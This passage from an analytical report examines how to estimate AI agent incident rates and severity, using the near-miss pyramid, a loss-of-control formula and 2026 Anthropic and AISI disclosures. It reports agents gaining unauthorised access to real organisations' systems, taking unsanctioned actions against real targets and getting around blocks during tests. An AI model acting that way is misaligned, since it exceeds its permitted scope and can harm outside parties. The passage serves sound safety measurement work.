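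Even that range is too narrow, because it assumes that the power law continues far beyond the data. The largest of 30 such losses would typically be around $300,000. The upper half of a lognormal distribution, another common model for losses, can have the same average logarithm as the power law. It would put about two of the 30 losses above $100,000, compared with three under the power law, and a few months of incidents are not enough to tell which model is closer. Yet the chance that a given loss exceeds $10 million is one in 1,000 under the power law and one in 28 million under the lognormal.

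Longer records don't always solve the problem. Edwards and colleagues had ten years of records on data breaches, but their model still fit the largest breaches poorly.

The Observatory's scores can't support this kind of extrapolation because they have no unit. Of the incidents scoring at least 5, 26% scored at least 6. Of those, 16% reached at least 7, and of those, 3% reached 8. Applying the first ratio to the missing step from 8 to 9 implies that one incident in 2,700 would score 9, while applying the last ratio implies one in 21,000. But the rubric's wording determines the size of each step, so neither figure means much. A few incidents have losses in natural units, such as an agent's mistaken transfer of about $270,000 in cryptocurrency. A usable severity series would need such figures for most incidents.

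### The near-miss pyramid

Industrial safety has a simpler rule for connecting mild and severe events. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), the American insurance engineer Herbert Heinrich proposed that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that injure nobody. Drawn as layers, these numbers form a pyramid. Many safety managers concluded that removing accidents from the bottom would remove a proportional number from the top. (The Observatory's 29 incidents at 7 and one at 8 match Heinrich's top two layers, but only by coincidence.)

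The ratio varies between studies. In 1969 Frank Bird, another insurance specialist, studied a much larger set of industrial accidents and found one serious injury for every 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses. Nobody can check Heinrich's figures, because the original records are lost. The pyramid can also mislead managers. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, although the site's rate of personal injuries was low. Falls and cuts mostly have different causes from explosions, so preventing them doesn't make an explosion much less likely.

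The same could happen with AI incidents. Suppose that in a year agents delete the wrong files 1,000 times, with a one in 100,000 chance of a severe outcome each time, and interfere with industrial equipment ten times, with a one in 100 chance each time. The expected number of severe outcomes is 0.01 from the deletions plus 0.1 from the interference, or 0.11. If developers halve the number of file deletions, the incident count falls by about half, but the expected number of severe outcomes falls by only 5%. If interference with equipment doubles instead, the count rises by 1% and the expected number of severe outcomes rises by 91%.

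Even without a fixed ratio of mild to severe incidents, a mild incident is informative if it shares a cause with the severe one. Shaffer Shane and colleagues make this argument by comparison with aviation, where near-miss reports can reveal a systemic fault before it causes a crash. An agent that finds a way around a block on deleting files might also get around a block on something more dangerous. If an agent deletes a drive because it misread an instruction, the incident is less informative about deliberate evasion.

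Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, expresses the shared part as a formula:

e = a × b

Here a is the chance that an agent attempts something outside its permitted scope at a given step, b is the chance that the environment lets the attempt take effect, and e is the chance of an actual breach. Mild incidents and blocked attempts are evidence about a. If a rises, severe incidents become more likely wherever agents have enough access to cause them. But b depends on permissions, isolation and backups, which differ between a hobbyist's laptop and a power station. a and b can also affect each other, since an agent may try different things after being blocked. A useful precursor series would therefore record the type of behaviour, whether anything blocked it, and what the agent could have reached.

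### Incidents in company and government tests

In summer 2026, several organisations disclosed that AI agents had acted against real targets during cybersecurity tests. Unlike the Observatory, these disclosures include a count of the runs in which no incident occurred.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents of unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, involving six of 141,006 runs. The *Incident Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that an agent took unsanctioned action aimed at real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI catalogued 19 such actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them in a single run, so the other 17, all by Anthropic's Mythos 5, came from nine runs.

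| Tests | Count | Runs | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, incidents | 3 | 141,006 | 2.1 per 100,000 | 0.4 to 6.2 per 100,000 |
| Anthropic, runs involved | 6 | 141,006 | 4.3 per 100,000 | 1.6 to 9.3 per 100,000 |
| AISI, all seven models | 10 | 122 | 8% | 4% to 15% |
| AISI, Mythos 5 | 9 | 43 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 35 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| AISI, the other five models | 0 | 44 | 0% | 0% to 7%, by the rule of three |

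The intervals are too narrow because they assume independent runs. Four of Anthropic's six runs were repeats of one exercise and affected the same organisation. At AISI, some agents reused what agents in other runs had left behind. If that dependence makes the 122 runs only as informative as 61 independent ones, the interval for all models widens to about 3% to 18%.

Anthropic also revised its count in a later assessment, adding a fourth incident, and a seventh run, from transcripts that the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and found no other case as severe. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. Neither is a rate per real opportunity, because many of the runs may have had no open route to an outside system.

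Pooling Anthropic's six runs with AISI's ten would give 16 in 141,128, or one in 8,800, a rate that describes neither set of tests. AISI counted attempts whether or not they succeeded, while Anthropic counted successful access. Anthropic's models had internet access by accident and AISI's had it by design, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic's denominator also covers many evaluations, while AISI's 122 runs all come from the one evaluation that set off an alarm. If AISI had run another 10,000 tests without a similar incident, its overall rate would be 0.1% instead of 8%.

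Differences in the tasks also affect incident rates. According to Bouke, developers' figures imply that agents coordinated outside their permitted scope about 47 times as often on tasks they never solved as on tasks they solved. Longer runs also give an agent more chances to break a limit. If an agent has a 1% chance of breaking a limit and a 1% chance of finishing the task properly at each attempt, 9% of runs with up to ten attempts will end in a breach, and 43% of runs with up to 100. Bouke audited 102 safety evaluations and found none that reported everything needed to correct for such differences.

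Anthropic's follow-up tests show how much the rate can vary with conditions. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. These figures estimate how often a model acts this way when it has the opportunity. Forecasting the rate in ordinary use would also require an estimate of how often similar opportunities arise there, and AISI cannot yet estimate how likely the behaviour is outside its tests.

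None of the incidents was a catastrophe. AISI found no evidence that its agents' actions caused real-world harm. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the security think tank IST, places three of the summer's incidents, including AISI's, at Level 2 of its loss-of-control scale.

Monitoring public posts could not have detected these incidents as they happened. The transcripts were in the testers' own records, and the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by late July had not noticed the activity. A target who complained on X would have had no transcript to attach, so the post would have scored 0 under the Observatory's scoring prompt. Even if the post had included a transcript, the Observatory would not have counted the incident, because it excludes experiments.
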